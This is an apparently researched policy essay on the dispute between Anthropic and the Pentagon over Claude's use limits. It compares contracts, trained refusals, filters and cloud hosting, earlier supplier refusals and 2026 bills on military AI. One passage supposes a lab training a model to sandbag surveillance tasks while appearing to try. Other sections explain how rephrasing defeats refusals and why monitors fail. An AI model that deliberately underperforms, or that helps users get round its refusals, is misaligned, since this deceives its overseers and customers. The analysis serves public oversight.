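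Even the contract was indirect, because the parties that agreed to Anthropic's policy were the platform partners whose systems ran Claude. Emil Michael's memorandum refers to Anthropic's contract "with our Prime contractor". If an official had misused Claude on one of those systems, Anthropic's most obvious legal claim might have been against a partner such as Palantir, on which it depended for access to the military. Anthropic would have learned of a forbidden use from the calls for exceptions that Michael described, but only when officials chose to make them.

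A contract that nobody can police still has some effect. Contractors' lawyers read it, officials who knowingly break it risk an internal investigation, and most people do roughly what they have signed. The Pentagon spent three months trying to remove Anthropic's two limits, which suggests that officials expected to be bound by them. This isn't conclusive, because Hegseth objected to vendors' limits on principle. A limit that depends on the customer's good faith also does least to restrain the officials most likely to abuse the model.

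### Refusals trained into the model

A refusal trained into a model still works after delivery, even on a network the lab cannot reach and with nobody monitoring it. When the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion, the majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government tasks. The judges accepted that the restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). That seems to contradict the California court's finding that Anthropic couldn't enforce its policy.

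The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which explains part of the difference. Presumably the agency's questions about dangerous pathogens resemble ones that Anthropic doesn't want the public's version to answer. The California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. The refusals may not all have come from training, because the commercial version also has filters that can intervene in real time.

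The incident shows that a built-in restriction can stop a government user, and that the lab will remove it when a customer has good reason to complain. It doesn't show that Claude Gov would have refused the two uses that Anthropic's contract ruled out. The appeals court mentioned more than one occasion, so it may have had other refusals in mind. However, Anthropic had already changed Claude Gov's safeguards to suit its users. For example, Claude Gov can analyse documents marked "Top Secret", according to *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, a copy of Judge Lin's March order.

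It would also be hard to train a model to refuse exactly those two uses. An agency running a surveillance programme could ask for the name behind a phone number in one request, a summary of that person's posts in the next and a list of the person's contacts after that. Each is an ordinary task in a lawful investigation. The model can't check whether there is a warrant, or how many other people the agency is investigating in the same way. With weapons, whether the lab's limit is broken depends on what happens after the model has finished. A model that ranks targets receives the same images and produces the same list whether an officer then reviews each target or the software sends the list straight to a drone.

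Users can also rephrase a refused request. Suppose a model refuses a surveillance request 90% of the time, and each new wording is an independent attempt. Ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and 22 attempts give a 90% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and the model would refuse some requests however they were worded. But an office that finds one wording that works can reuse it for every file.

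The Pentagon would probably find an inconvenient refusal before it adopted a new version of Claude. Each new version had to pass tests with prompts that imitated real work, and the testers compared its answers with those of people and with model baselines. If the model refused too much, the Pentagon could ask for changes or keep the old version. The "minimal refusal rates" in OpenAI's disputed draft contract suggest what the Pentagon would ask for.

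A lab could get around the testing by hiding the restriction, for instance by training the model to do surveillance work badly while appearing to try. The government told Judge Lin it feared something like this, though there is no evidence that Anthropic did it. Hiding a restriction would deceive the customer and count as sabotage even on Judge Henderson's narrow reading of the law. An honest lab has to be open about what its model refuses, which gives the buyer a chance to negotiate for the refusal to be removed.

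### Filters, cloud hosting and engineers on site

A filter is a separate program that reads requests or answers and can block them. Claude Gov's monitor could read them but not block them. OpenAI says it kept the power to block. It told Axios that it has full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around its models, and that the contract strongly protects this discretion.

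| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's models on classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or monitor | Records risk scores but cannot block a prompt | OpenAI runs its own filters and says it can block uses |
| Access to the results | Anthropic has none | Presumably OpenAI's cleared staff |
| Hosting | Anthropic hands over the model and cannot then alter it or shut it down | Only in the cloud |
| Lab's staff | Supply the model and respond to feedback | Cleared engineers work with the military |
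| Source | Facts the government did not dispute | OpenAI's own account |

If OpenAI's account is accurate, it can detect far more than Anthropic could. A filter can look at many requests together, so a million searches for the owners of phones would stand out even if each one looked innocent. Cloud hosting protects the filter, because a customer with its own copy of the model could run it without one. It may also let OpenAI cut off access. But cloud hosting guarantees neither an effective filter nor the ability to cut off access, which depend on who runs the servers on the classified network and who may read the logs. Outside cloud companies helped deploy Claude Gov, and Anthropic still could not read the prompts or shut the model down.

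Filters also make mistakes, and forbidden uses are probably rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is for a forbidden use, and a filter catches 90% of those prompts but also flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Out of a million prompts, it flags 90 forbidden ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Blocking every flagged prompt would interrupt legitimate work, some of it perhaps in combat. If people reviewed the flags instead, at five minutes each, the work would take about 840 hours, or a 40-hour week for 21 people. The reviewers would need security clearances and enough knowledge of the missions to tell a lawful search from a forbidden one.

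OpenAI's cleared engineers could do some of this work. They might also notice things no filter can detect, such as whether an officer really examines a list of targets before approving it. But they see only what the customer shows them. They can't tell the public or colleagues without clearances about classified operations, and the Pentagon can withdraw their access.

Sam Altman has also told staff to stay out of operational decisions. Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* quotes a transcript, reviewed by CNBC, of a March meeting in which he said employees might think the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." He was talking about whether an operation is wise, not whether it breaks OpenAI's contract, and a military supplier can hardly let its engineers vote on military operations. Still, an engineer who heard that may hesitate to report an odd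 search.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it dangerous for a lab to use any of these tools, because the majority treated a supplier's control over its model as a risk in itself. On that reasoning, a lab becomes more of a supply chain risk as it gets better at enforcing its limits. Anthropic could answer that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", a phrase Bot Mutiny quotes from the case. OpenAI would find that harder to say if it controls the filters and can withdraw its service. The Pentagon has no obvious reason to exclude OpenAI now, since the company accepted "all lawful purposes", but a filter that blocked part of an operation could give it one. Google avoided some of this danger by agreeing to adjust its filters at the government's request, but that makes the filters much less useful for enforcing Google's limits.

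### What Anthropic knew about two operations

The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro on January 3 shows that a lab without access to logs has to ask how its model was used. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports that Anthropic put into the appeals court's record say the company raised its concerns with Palantir.

The California court could not tell from the government's record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, or thought the task immoral or illegal. Stanciuc reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) that the appeals court described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in the operation. Michael wrote that the contract clearly permitted this use, and Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

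The Pentagon probably did not breach Anthropic's terms. Capturing a foreign leader is not domestic surveillance, and nothing suggests that Claude attacked anyone without human approval. But asking the question harmed Anthropic. Michael wrote that it "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Other labs now have a reason not to ask, even though a lab in Anthropic's position has few other ways to find out whether the Pentagon is following the lab's terms.

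Anthropic seems to have known even less about a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the war with Iran. Claude was reportedly running in Maven at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

His answer fits the court's findings and exposes a problem with Anthropic's limit on weapons, which depended on a person approving each attack. If Amodei could not find out whether Claude was used in a particular strike, he presumably could not find out whether anyone had properly reviewed Claude's part in it. He may have known from general briefings that Maven's procedures require human approval, but he would not have known from them what happened in a given strike. An officer who trusts the software and approves a target after a few seconds meets the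 limit as written, even though such a quick approval defeats much of its purpose.

Nobody outside the government can yet say whether that happened at Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By June Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which is unlikely to have made officials more forthcoming. But Anthropic had no access to prompts and scores even before the dispute, so a company on good terms with the Pentagon would also have had to rely on what officials chose to tell it.

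### Ending the contract

If a lab does learn of a breach, it may be able to end the contract. OpenAI said in a published Q&A about its agreement that it could do so if the government violated the terms, and added, "We don't expect that to happen." In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Duffy argues that this freedom to leave is the only thing in the agreement that can force the government to comply. She accepts that OpenAI's technical safeguards are "not insignificant", but objects that Anthropic also assumed it was free to leave.

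The government punished Anthropic even though Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Duffy points out that, more than a week before the deadline, a senior defence official told Axios the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand". A lab that ends its contract over a breach would force the Pentagon's hand in much the same way, so it might be punished too.

The government also decided when Anthropic could stop supplying Claude. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during the six-month phase-out, and Hegseth had already mentioned the Defense Production Act. Anthropic had promised a smooth transition, so no court had to decide whether these threats were lawful. But the threats suggest that a supplier might not be able to leave immediately during a war.

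OpenAI may be able to end access to its models, which Anthropic could not do, so OpenAI's threat to terminate should deter breaches more effectively. However, the Pentagon now has several suppliers on its classified networks, so losing one would probably disrupt its work less. Suppose OpenAI has a 10% chance of discovering a breach and a 30% chance of ending the contract if it does, and its departure would delay the Pentagon's work by 30 days. The expected delay from a breach is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 30, or 0.9 days. These numbers are illustrative, but a penalty that small would hardly deter an official who thought the forbidden use was important.

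Duffy goes slightly too far in calling termination the only means of forcing compliance. A lab could also sue or publicise the breach, although classification rules might limit what it could reveal. Judge Lin's ruling, which came months after the article, gives a lab that speaks out some protection, though not against an exclusion like the one the D.C. Circuit upheld. Axios quoted Altman as saying of a possible dispute with the Pentagon over what is legal, "If we have to take on that fight we will". It is impossible to know in advance whether OpenAI would do it, and a company with more government business has more to lose from such a fight.

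None of these remedies works against a breach that stays secret. An agency that used a language model in a secret programme like the one that collected Americans' phone records would have strong reasons to hide this from the model's supplier. A supplier without access to prompts or logs would probably learn about it from press reports, if at all.

Better access to information would help more than a stronger right to leave. Anthropic's contract, for instance, could have let a few of the company's cleared employees read Claude Gov's risk scores. If this raised the chance of discovering a breach from 10% to 80%, the expected loss in the example above would rise from 0.9 days to about a week. The Pentagon would also find it harder to call this a veto, since reading a score doesn't stop anyone from using the model. But the lab would still have to report its own customer and risk punishment, which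 is a reason to give the job to independent auditors instead.

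## What happened when earlier technology suppliers refused

Anthropic's refusal is less than a year old, so its effects are harder to judge than those of earlier refusals. Google left a Pentagon drone project in 2018, three large companies restricted their facial recognition software in 2020, and Microsoft cut off part of an Israeli intelligence unit's cloud service in 2025. Outside the technology industry, drug makers began refusing to supply drugs for American executions in 2011. The number of other suppliers these buyers could turn to ranged from almost none to dozens.

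### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to find people and objects in drone footage. Google joined it quietly through a contractor, ECS Federal. When the work became public in March 2018, several employees resigned and thousands signed a petition (The Intercept, 2019). On June 1, news broke that Google would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. Google executives had played down the contract as a $9 million deal, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year (The Intercept, 2018).

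The Pentagon had many other companies to choose from. More than 100 had attended an industry event about the project in October 2017, according to Fortune (2018), and some of Google's large competitors had wanted Google's contract. In March 2019, the month that contract ended, Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019) reported that Anduril was working on Maven. Palantir, whose later Maven system ran Claude, had reportedly joined by December (The Next Web, 2019). Microsoft took on related work worth $30 million from 2019, and Amazon another $20 million from 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics.

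Google gave about nine months' notice, so the Pentagon may never have been without a supplier. Google's engineers may have been better at the work than their replacements, but nobody has published a comparison.

The refusal did change Google's conduct. On June 7, 2018, it published AI principles promising not to build weapons or any surveillance technology that violates international norms. That October it dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because the work might have conflicted with the principles. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the pledge and urged Google to support a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons and to invite Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to do the same. The Arms Control Association was unsure whether the principles could hold Google to account or stop it from joining similar projects.

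Google dropped its pledge limiting military and surveillance uses of its AI in February 2025, after six years and eight months. It argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Fortune reported that Google told staff it "proudly" works with the US military after it signed its classified deal in 2026. Google's executives could end the pledge by editing a web page, but a treaty would have bound Google's competitors too, and Google could not have ended it alone.

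### Facial recognition in June 2020

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against racist policing spread across the United States. Over four days in June, three companies limited their sales of facial recognition. IBM left the general-purpose facial recognition market. Its letter to Congress objected to the use of the technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020). Meyer's *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (2020) noted that the objection also covered other vendors' products.

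Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for one year, with an exception for groups that look for missing children and rescue trafficking victims, according to FEDagent's *IBM, Amazon Halt Use of Facial Recognition for Law Enforcement*. Microsoft's commitment not to sell facial recognition to police had no fixed end date and would last until a law was in place, Smart Cities Dive reported. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to US police at the time, according to Asians in Tech's *Major players pull out of selling facial recognition technology* (2020), so it gave up only possible future sales.

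Most police departments had nothing to replace when the three companies withdrew, because they had never bought facial recognition from them. Departments mostly bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from websites and social media. Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its product by January 2020, and in 2023 its chief executive said US police had run nearly a million searches. Route Fifty's *IBM bows out of facial recognition market* (2020) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held most of the market, which would have made these refusals powerful. That may have been true of general image-recognition services, but not of facial recognition sold to police.

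All three companies had asked for legislation, and New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) urged lawmakers to act while the companies held back. Congress passed no such law during Amazon's one-year pause. Some cities and states did act, but it is hard to credit the companies for that. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using facial recognition a year before the companies' announcements, and Washington State had passed rules in March 2020. Boston adopted a ban two weeks after the announcements, but the protests that moved the companies were also putting pressure on city councils. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020 but loosened it in 2022.

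The companies' own restrictions lasted better than Google's pledge. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft explicitly barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's record is more mixed. In 2023 it signed a contract worth about £55 million with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that includes face matching, though IBM said the system was not general-purpose facial recognition.

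An Illinois law did constrain Clearview. Since 2008 it has required companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints, and the ACLU sued Clearview under it. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell its database to police in Illinois for five years. Three of the world's largest technology companies had not kept a product like Clearview's from any police department, because they did not control its sale.

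### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft had the technical means to cut off its customer. Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud from 2022. The unit had concluded that its own computers could not "bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls", according to intelligence sources cited in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025).

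Microsoft's terms prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but it took about three years to act. The company does not read customers' data when it investigates them, and it began this investigation only after *The Guardian* published its story on August 6, 2025. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information the company could not access. Once Microsoft knew what to look for, its own business records showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the report. Microsoft disabled those services on September 25.

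By then Unit 8200 had had 50 days to prepare. Up to 8,000 terabytes left the Dutch data centre soon after the story appeared, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Copying that much data at 100 gigabits per second takes about a week. Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reports that military officials told Israeli reporters the unit had backed everything up and lost no information.

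The data probably went to Amazon, though no company or official has confirmed this. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that Israel planned to move it there, according to the paper's joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, republished by The Wire. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says only that, according to public reporting, the ministry apparently planned to use a competing cloud.

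Israel already had suppliers that could not refuse. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel called Nimbus. According to documents obtained in the same investigation, the contract reportedly forbids both companies to restrict how Israel uses their services, even if Israel breaks their terms, and imposes heavy financial penalties if they do. Their willingness to accept this was reportedly one reason they won the contract over Microsoft. An "all lawful uses" clause gives the Pentagon similar but weaker protection, because the use must be lawful under American law. The Nimbus contract also requires lawful use, but under Israeli law.

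One report suggests that Microsoft's action did cause some disruption. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* describes a court filing in the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the October 7 attacks. In a statement included in the filing, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, says Israeli authorities have been unable to open the original recordings of his calls since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked access. If so, the backup was not as complete as officials claimed. Only one small outlet has reported the filing. But the Shin Bet had no obvious reason to invent a problem that helps the defendant, and the military had good reason to say it had lost nothing.

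Microsoft still supplies the ministry with cloud and AI services, including language translation. An earlier Associated Press investigation, carried by Fortune, found that the military had used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence gathered through mass surveillance. Outsiders can't tell whether the military still uses Microsoft's translation service for any of that work.

The ministry has been leaving Microsoft anyway. By May 2026 defence units had reportedly moved much of their computing to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft with mainly simple applications such as office software, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The refusal may have sped up the shift, but Nimbus was already drawing Israeli ministries away, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager*. EFF, a digital rights group, urged Google and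 Amazon to follow Microsoft's example and complained that neither had been as responsive. Under the reported terms of Nimbus, the two companies would have had to break their contract to do so.

### Drugs for American executions

The drug makers had the most success. Sodium thiopental, the first drug in the standard method of lethal injection, made the prisoner unconscious. All of the American supply came from one company, Hospira, according to Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*. A shortage had delayed or cancelled executions in five states by the time Hospira stopped making the drug in January 2011, the German broadcaster DW reported. Hospira had planned to move production to Italy, but Italian authorities wanted an assurance that none of the drug would reach executioners, which the company could not give.

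States then had to find another source or another drug. Some had already imported thiopental from a small London wholesaler that operated from the back of a driving school. Dyer (2011) reported in *UK urges rest of Europe to also ban export of "execution drugs"* that Britain restricted exports of thiopental in November 2010 and of three more execution drugs the following April. According to the ACLU, the European Union imposed its own controls in December 2011, which required exporters to get permission from national authorities to sell thiopental abroad.

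Oklahoma switched to another sedative, pentobarbital, and other states followed. Its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, then changed its distribution so that American wholesalers could not supply the drug to prisons. Fresenius Kabi, Teva and Hikma set similar restrictions when states adopted their drugs, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Louisiana chose pentobarbital in 2010 but later could not get it either, according to Jamaica Observer's *Europe at origin of chronic US execution dilemma* (2014). In 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, became the last maker of federally approved drugs used in executions to block their sale for that purpose.

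The European rules also gave suppliers leverage because American hospitals needed the same drugs. In 2013 Missouri planned to execute Allen Nicklasson with propofol, a common anaesthetic. A German company subject to the EU rules made 90% of the American supply, and US surgeons used the drug up to 50 million times a year, according to Scientific American. If the execution had led the EU to restrict exports, hospitals across the country could have run short. Missouri's governor postponed the execution and sent back the propofol. But the state soon got another drug, pentobarbital, from a different source and executed Nicklasson about seven weeks after the original date. In 2014 Missouri executed ten people, as many as Texas.

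Missouri got its new supply from a compounding pharmacy, a business that mixes drugs to order without federal approval of each product. Texas also used one. Many states passed laws to keep such suppliers' names secret, which protected the suppliers from the public pressure that had worked on larger companies. Like open-weight models, compounding pharmacies let a buyer get a working product without the original manufacturer's consent.

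Annual executions fell from 52 in 2009 to 20 in 2016, but they had been falling since 1999, when there were 98 and the drugs were easy to get. The earlier decline averaged about 6% a year. If it had continued at that rate, states would have carried out about 285 executions from 2010 to 2016, but they carried out 254. The difference of 31, or 11%, is a rough estimate of how many executions the shortage prevented. It could easily be wrong, because courts were also blocking executions and juries were imposing fewer death sentences. Still, the Death Penalty Information Center attributed part of the drop in 2010 to the shortage, according to DW. By 2025 the number had risen to 47, slightly more than in 2010.

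Drug companies' refusals to supply executions affected some states much more than others. South Carolina carried out no executions between 2011 and 2024, largely because it could not get drugs, and resumed after passing a secrecy law. Ohio's governor repeatedly postponed executions after 2019 because he feared that drug companies would stop selling the state medicines for patients if it used their products in executions.

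The refusals also changed how prisoners died. All US executions in 2011 were by lethal injection, but states later turned to untested drugs and other methods. In January 2014 Ohio used a new combination of two drugs on Dennis McGuire, who gasped and struggled for much of the roughly 25 minutes he took to die. The Washington Diplomat reported that legislators that year proposed electrocution in Virginia and firing squads in Wyoming and Missouri. Alabama first used nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025. So the refusals probably prevented some executions and made others more painful.

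### Which refusals had lasting effects

| | Other suppliers | Time to replace | Did the use stop? | Did laws or other firms follow? | Did the refusal last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google, 2018** | Many | Little or none | No | No law; Microsoft and Amazon took related work | Until 2025 |
| **Facial recognition, 2020** | Many specialist vendors | None for most police departments | No | Some city and state laws, probably for other reasons | Mostly, though IBM later sold face matching in Britain |
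| **Microsoft, 2025** | Amazon and Google | Probably weeks | Probably not, despite some reported loss of access | Neither competitor followed | Yes, for the disabled services |
| **Execution drugs, from 2011** | One US source of thiopental and few makers of substitutes | Weeks in Missouri, 13 years in South Carolina | It slowed, and stopped for years in some states | British and EU controls; the other approved manufacturers | Yes, but states found other sources |

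The drug makers' refusal had the largest effect, partly because states had few suppliers, those suppliers could control who received their products, and European law stopped exporters who might otherwise have sold the drugs. States also needed the same companies for ordinary medicine, and getting around the restrictions put that supply at risk. Still, the shortage mostly delayed executions, because a determined state could change its drug or its method.

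How long a refusal lasted mattered less than how many suppliers it covered. Amazon's pause on police use of Rekognition has lasted beyond its original one-year term, but police still run facial recognition searches with other companies' software. The Illinois settlement, by contrast, bound a company that was willing to sell. The settlement suggests that law can work even where there are many suppliers, at least against a company within a court's jurisdiction.

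The earlier refusals also had milder consequences than Anthropic's. The Pentagon did not exclude Google after 2018, and Israel kept buying from Microsoft after 2025. Google and Microsoft could each refuse one use and keep the rest of the customer's business, which Anthropic tried and failed to do. Google was later able to return to military AI, so the mild consequences may have made it easier for Google both to refuse and to reverse its refusal.

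Four cases cannot establish which of these conditions matters most. Even if the number of suppliers made no difference, the drug case would come out best by chance one time in four. The drug makers also had few competitors, legal support and leverage over hospitals, so we can't tell from their success which of the three was necessary. All four refusals made the news, so we may be missing others that stayed private, including some that ended a project and some where the buyer replaced the supplier within a day.

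A better test would start from a list of refusals drawn up before anyone looked at the results. It would need cases where some of the conditions held without the others, especially one where a supplier with very few competitors refused without the backing of a law. Anthropic's refusal comes fairly close to that case, and the Pentagon still replaced Claude within months.

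## What US law would have to say to bind every supplier

Illinois restrained Clearview because its law applied to a company that was willing to sell. Congress could go further and restrain the buyer. A statute forbidding the Pentagon to use AI for bulk surveillance of Americans would apply whether the model came from Anthropic, xAI or a free download. The Pentagon could not avoid that limit by switching vendors, as it can when only one vendor sets it.

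If Congress made a use unlawful, every contract with an "all lawful uses" clause would stop permitting it, without renegotiation. All eight suppliers on the Pentagon's classified networks would then have the same limit, including those that never asked for one.

### What a binding rule needs

The NSA collected phone records in bulk for years under a statute that was supposed to limit it, so passing a law is not enough. To hold against officials who want to get around it, a rule needs:

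1. Definitions clear enough that a lawyer can't argue an ordinary case of the forbidden use out of them.
2. Coverage of contractors and of data the government buys. Otherwise officials can pay somebody else to do the work.
3. Inspection by people outside the programme, even when the programme is classified.
4. A penalty for those who break the rule.
5. Someone who can invoke it before a court, or another body with the power to stop the use.
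6. No power to waive the rule for the official it restrains.

### The Pentagon's directive on weapons

Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, told an Armed Services Committee hearing that Congress had given the military "really no guidelines" and "really no law" on AI, according to Newswav. She was nearly right about autonomous weapons, where the main rule is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition.

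*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service. On her reading, a person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

The senior officials who review autonomous weapons can also ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review for an "urgent military need". Congress has responded in three successive defence bills by requiring the Pentagon to report to it, but none of the bills lets Congress stop a weapon. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves, and notify the committees within 30 days of each waiver. Basumallik and colleagues found a gap in the newest bill, which requires the Pentagon to state how long it expects a waiver to last but not to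 report when the waiver runs longer.

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave Hegseth until September 3 to update the directive and told him to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Annual reviews could keep the rule up to date with the technology, but they also give each defence secretary regular chances to loosen it.

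For language models, the most important change would be to widen the directive's scope, which may not cover a model that only picks targets. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." CSIS would go further and treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system.

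### Surveillance and bought data

Surveillance law is older and stricter, but it mostly concerns how the government gets information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to location records that police demand from phone companies. The Court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy such records, and it expressly excluded national security collection from its ruling.

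The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) meets more of the six requirements than any rule on military AI. Congress passed it in 1978, after Senate investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and antiwar protesters. It generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before intercepting communications inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Officials who intercept them without legal authority commit a crime, and their victims can sue. But FISA does not cover buying a file from a data broker, because that is not interception.

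Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work that FISA doesn't cover. It lets agencies collect publicly available information about Americans under procedures that the attorney general approves, and the Pentagon's manual for those procedures counts anything the public can buy as publicly available. A president can rewrite the order without Congress, and it gives nobody a right to sue. A future statute could copy one useful provision, which bars an intelligence agency from asking anyone else to do what the order forbids the agency to do.

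The Pentagon is right that mass surveillance is illegal if the term means recording everyone's phone calls, but current law probably allows the Pentagon to run a language model over location data it has bought.

In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. The bill would have covered the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but perhaps not an ordinary military command. A ban on purchases also would not affect data an agency already holds, so Congress would need to limit how agencies analyze data as well.

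### The bills of 2026

The dispute with Anthropic seems to have prompted some of the year's proposals to bind every supplier. In March, Senator Adam Schiff was drafting limits on the two uses that Anthropic had refused, which Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) described as central to the standoff. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee moved to regulate these uses for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang attributes the bills more broadly to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, including Hegseth's January order. That order came before Anthropic's public refusal, so some of the bills might have appeared without the dispute.

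Three Senate bills show the range of possible wording. Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in March. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 2, with no cosponsors at the time, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 8. All four senators are Democrats.

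| | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Coons and Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected from surveillance | Anyone in the United States | "United States persons" in the country | Anyone "reasonably believed to be" in the country |
| Surveillance still allowed | With an "individualized, articulable legal basis" | For cybersecurity, specific threats to the military, or with consent | With a warrant, or "in accordance with applicable provisions of law" |
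| Limit on weapons | No lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | No autonomous weapons except listed defensive and non-lethal ones | No lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Flexibility for weapons | The secretary can waive the limit for a year at a time | The secretary certifies each excepted system | Some unmonitored weapons can avoid the oversight rules |

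Slotkin's bill would close two large gaps. Its surveillance limit applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it covers purchased data. It also cites Directive 3000.09 by its 2023 date, so Hegseth could not loosen that part of the law by rewriting the directive. However, the bill contains no penalty, no right to sue and nothing about contractors.

Gillibrand's definitions are the most useful for limiting surveillance because they describe the steps of the work. Her bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI to match an American's identity across datasets, map the person's routines or contacts, assign a risk score, or build a dossier. An inspector could look for each of these in a system's logs. A separate limit on commercial data is much weaker because it applies only when the "primary purpose" is to circumvent legal protections, and officials are unlikely to put that purpose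 in writing. The bill should also make clear how far its exception for activity that federal law expressly authorises extends. The exception appears at the end of the last item on the list, selecting people for investigation, but a lawyer could argue that it covers the whole list.

Coons and Reed's bill would put the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law without making it much clearer. It sets two levels, based on how dangerous a failure would be, but does not state what a person must do at either one. It would also replace the directive's three reviewers with one, the under secretary for research and engineering (Emil Michael's post), who would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding.

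The Coons-Reed surveillance ban requires a warrant but exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". OpenAI's contract uses nearly the same phrase, and in both cases it is unclear whether the ban covers anything that is now lawful. The sponsors' summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), describes a prohibition on warrantless monitoring but omits the exception. In Responsible Statecraft, a critic named González called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI. That criticism is fair when applied to the Coons-Reed wording on surveillance, but less fair when applied to Gillibrand's.

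All three bills restrict only the Department of Defense. The FBI or the immigration service could still run the same model on the same location data, so even the best of them would bind every Pentagon supplier but not every agency that might want the surveillance.

### A database of phones

Suppose an intelligence office in the Pentagon buys location records for a million phones in the United States and asks a model which owners attended a protest. The office would currently need to connect the search to an authorised mission. If it could, nothing in FISA, the executive order, or the Fourth Amendment as courts have so far applied it would clearly prohibit the search.

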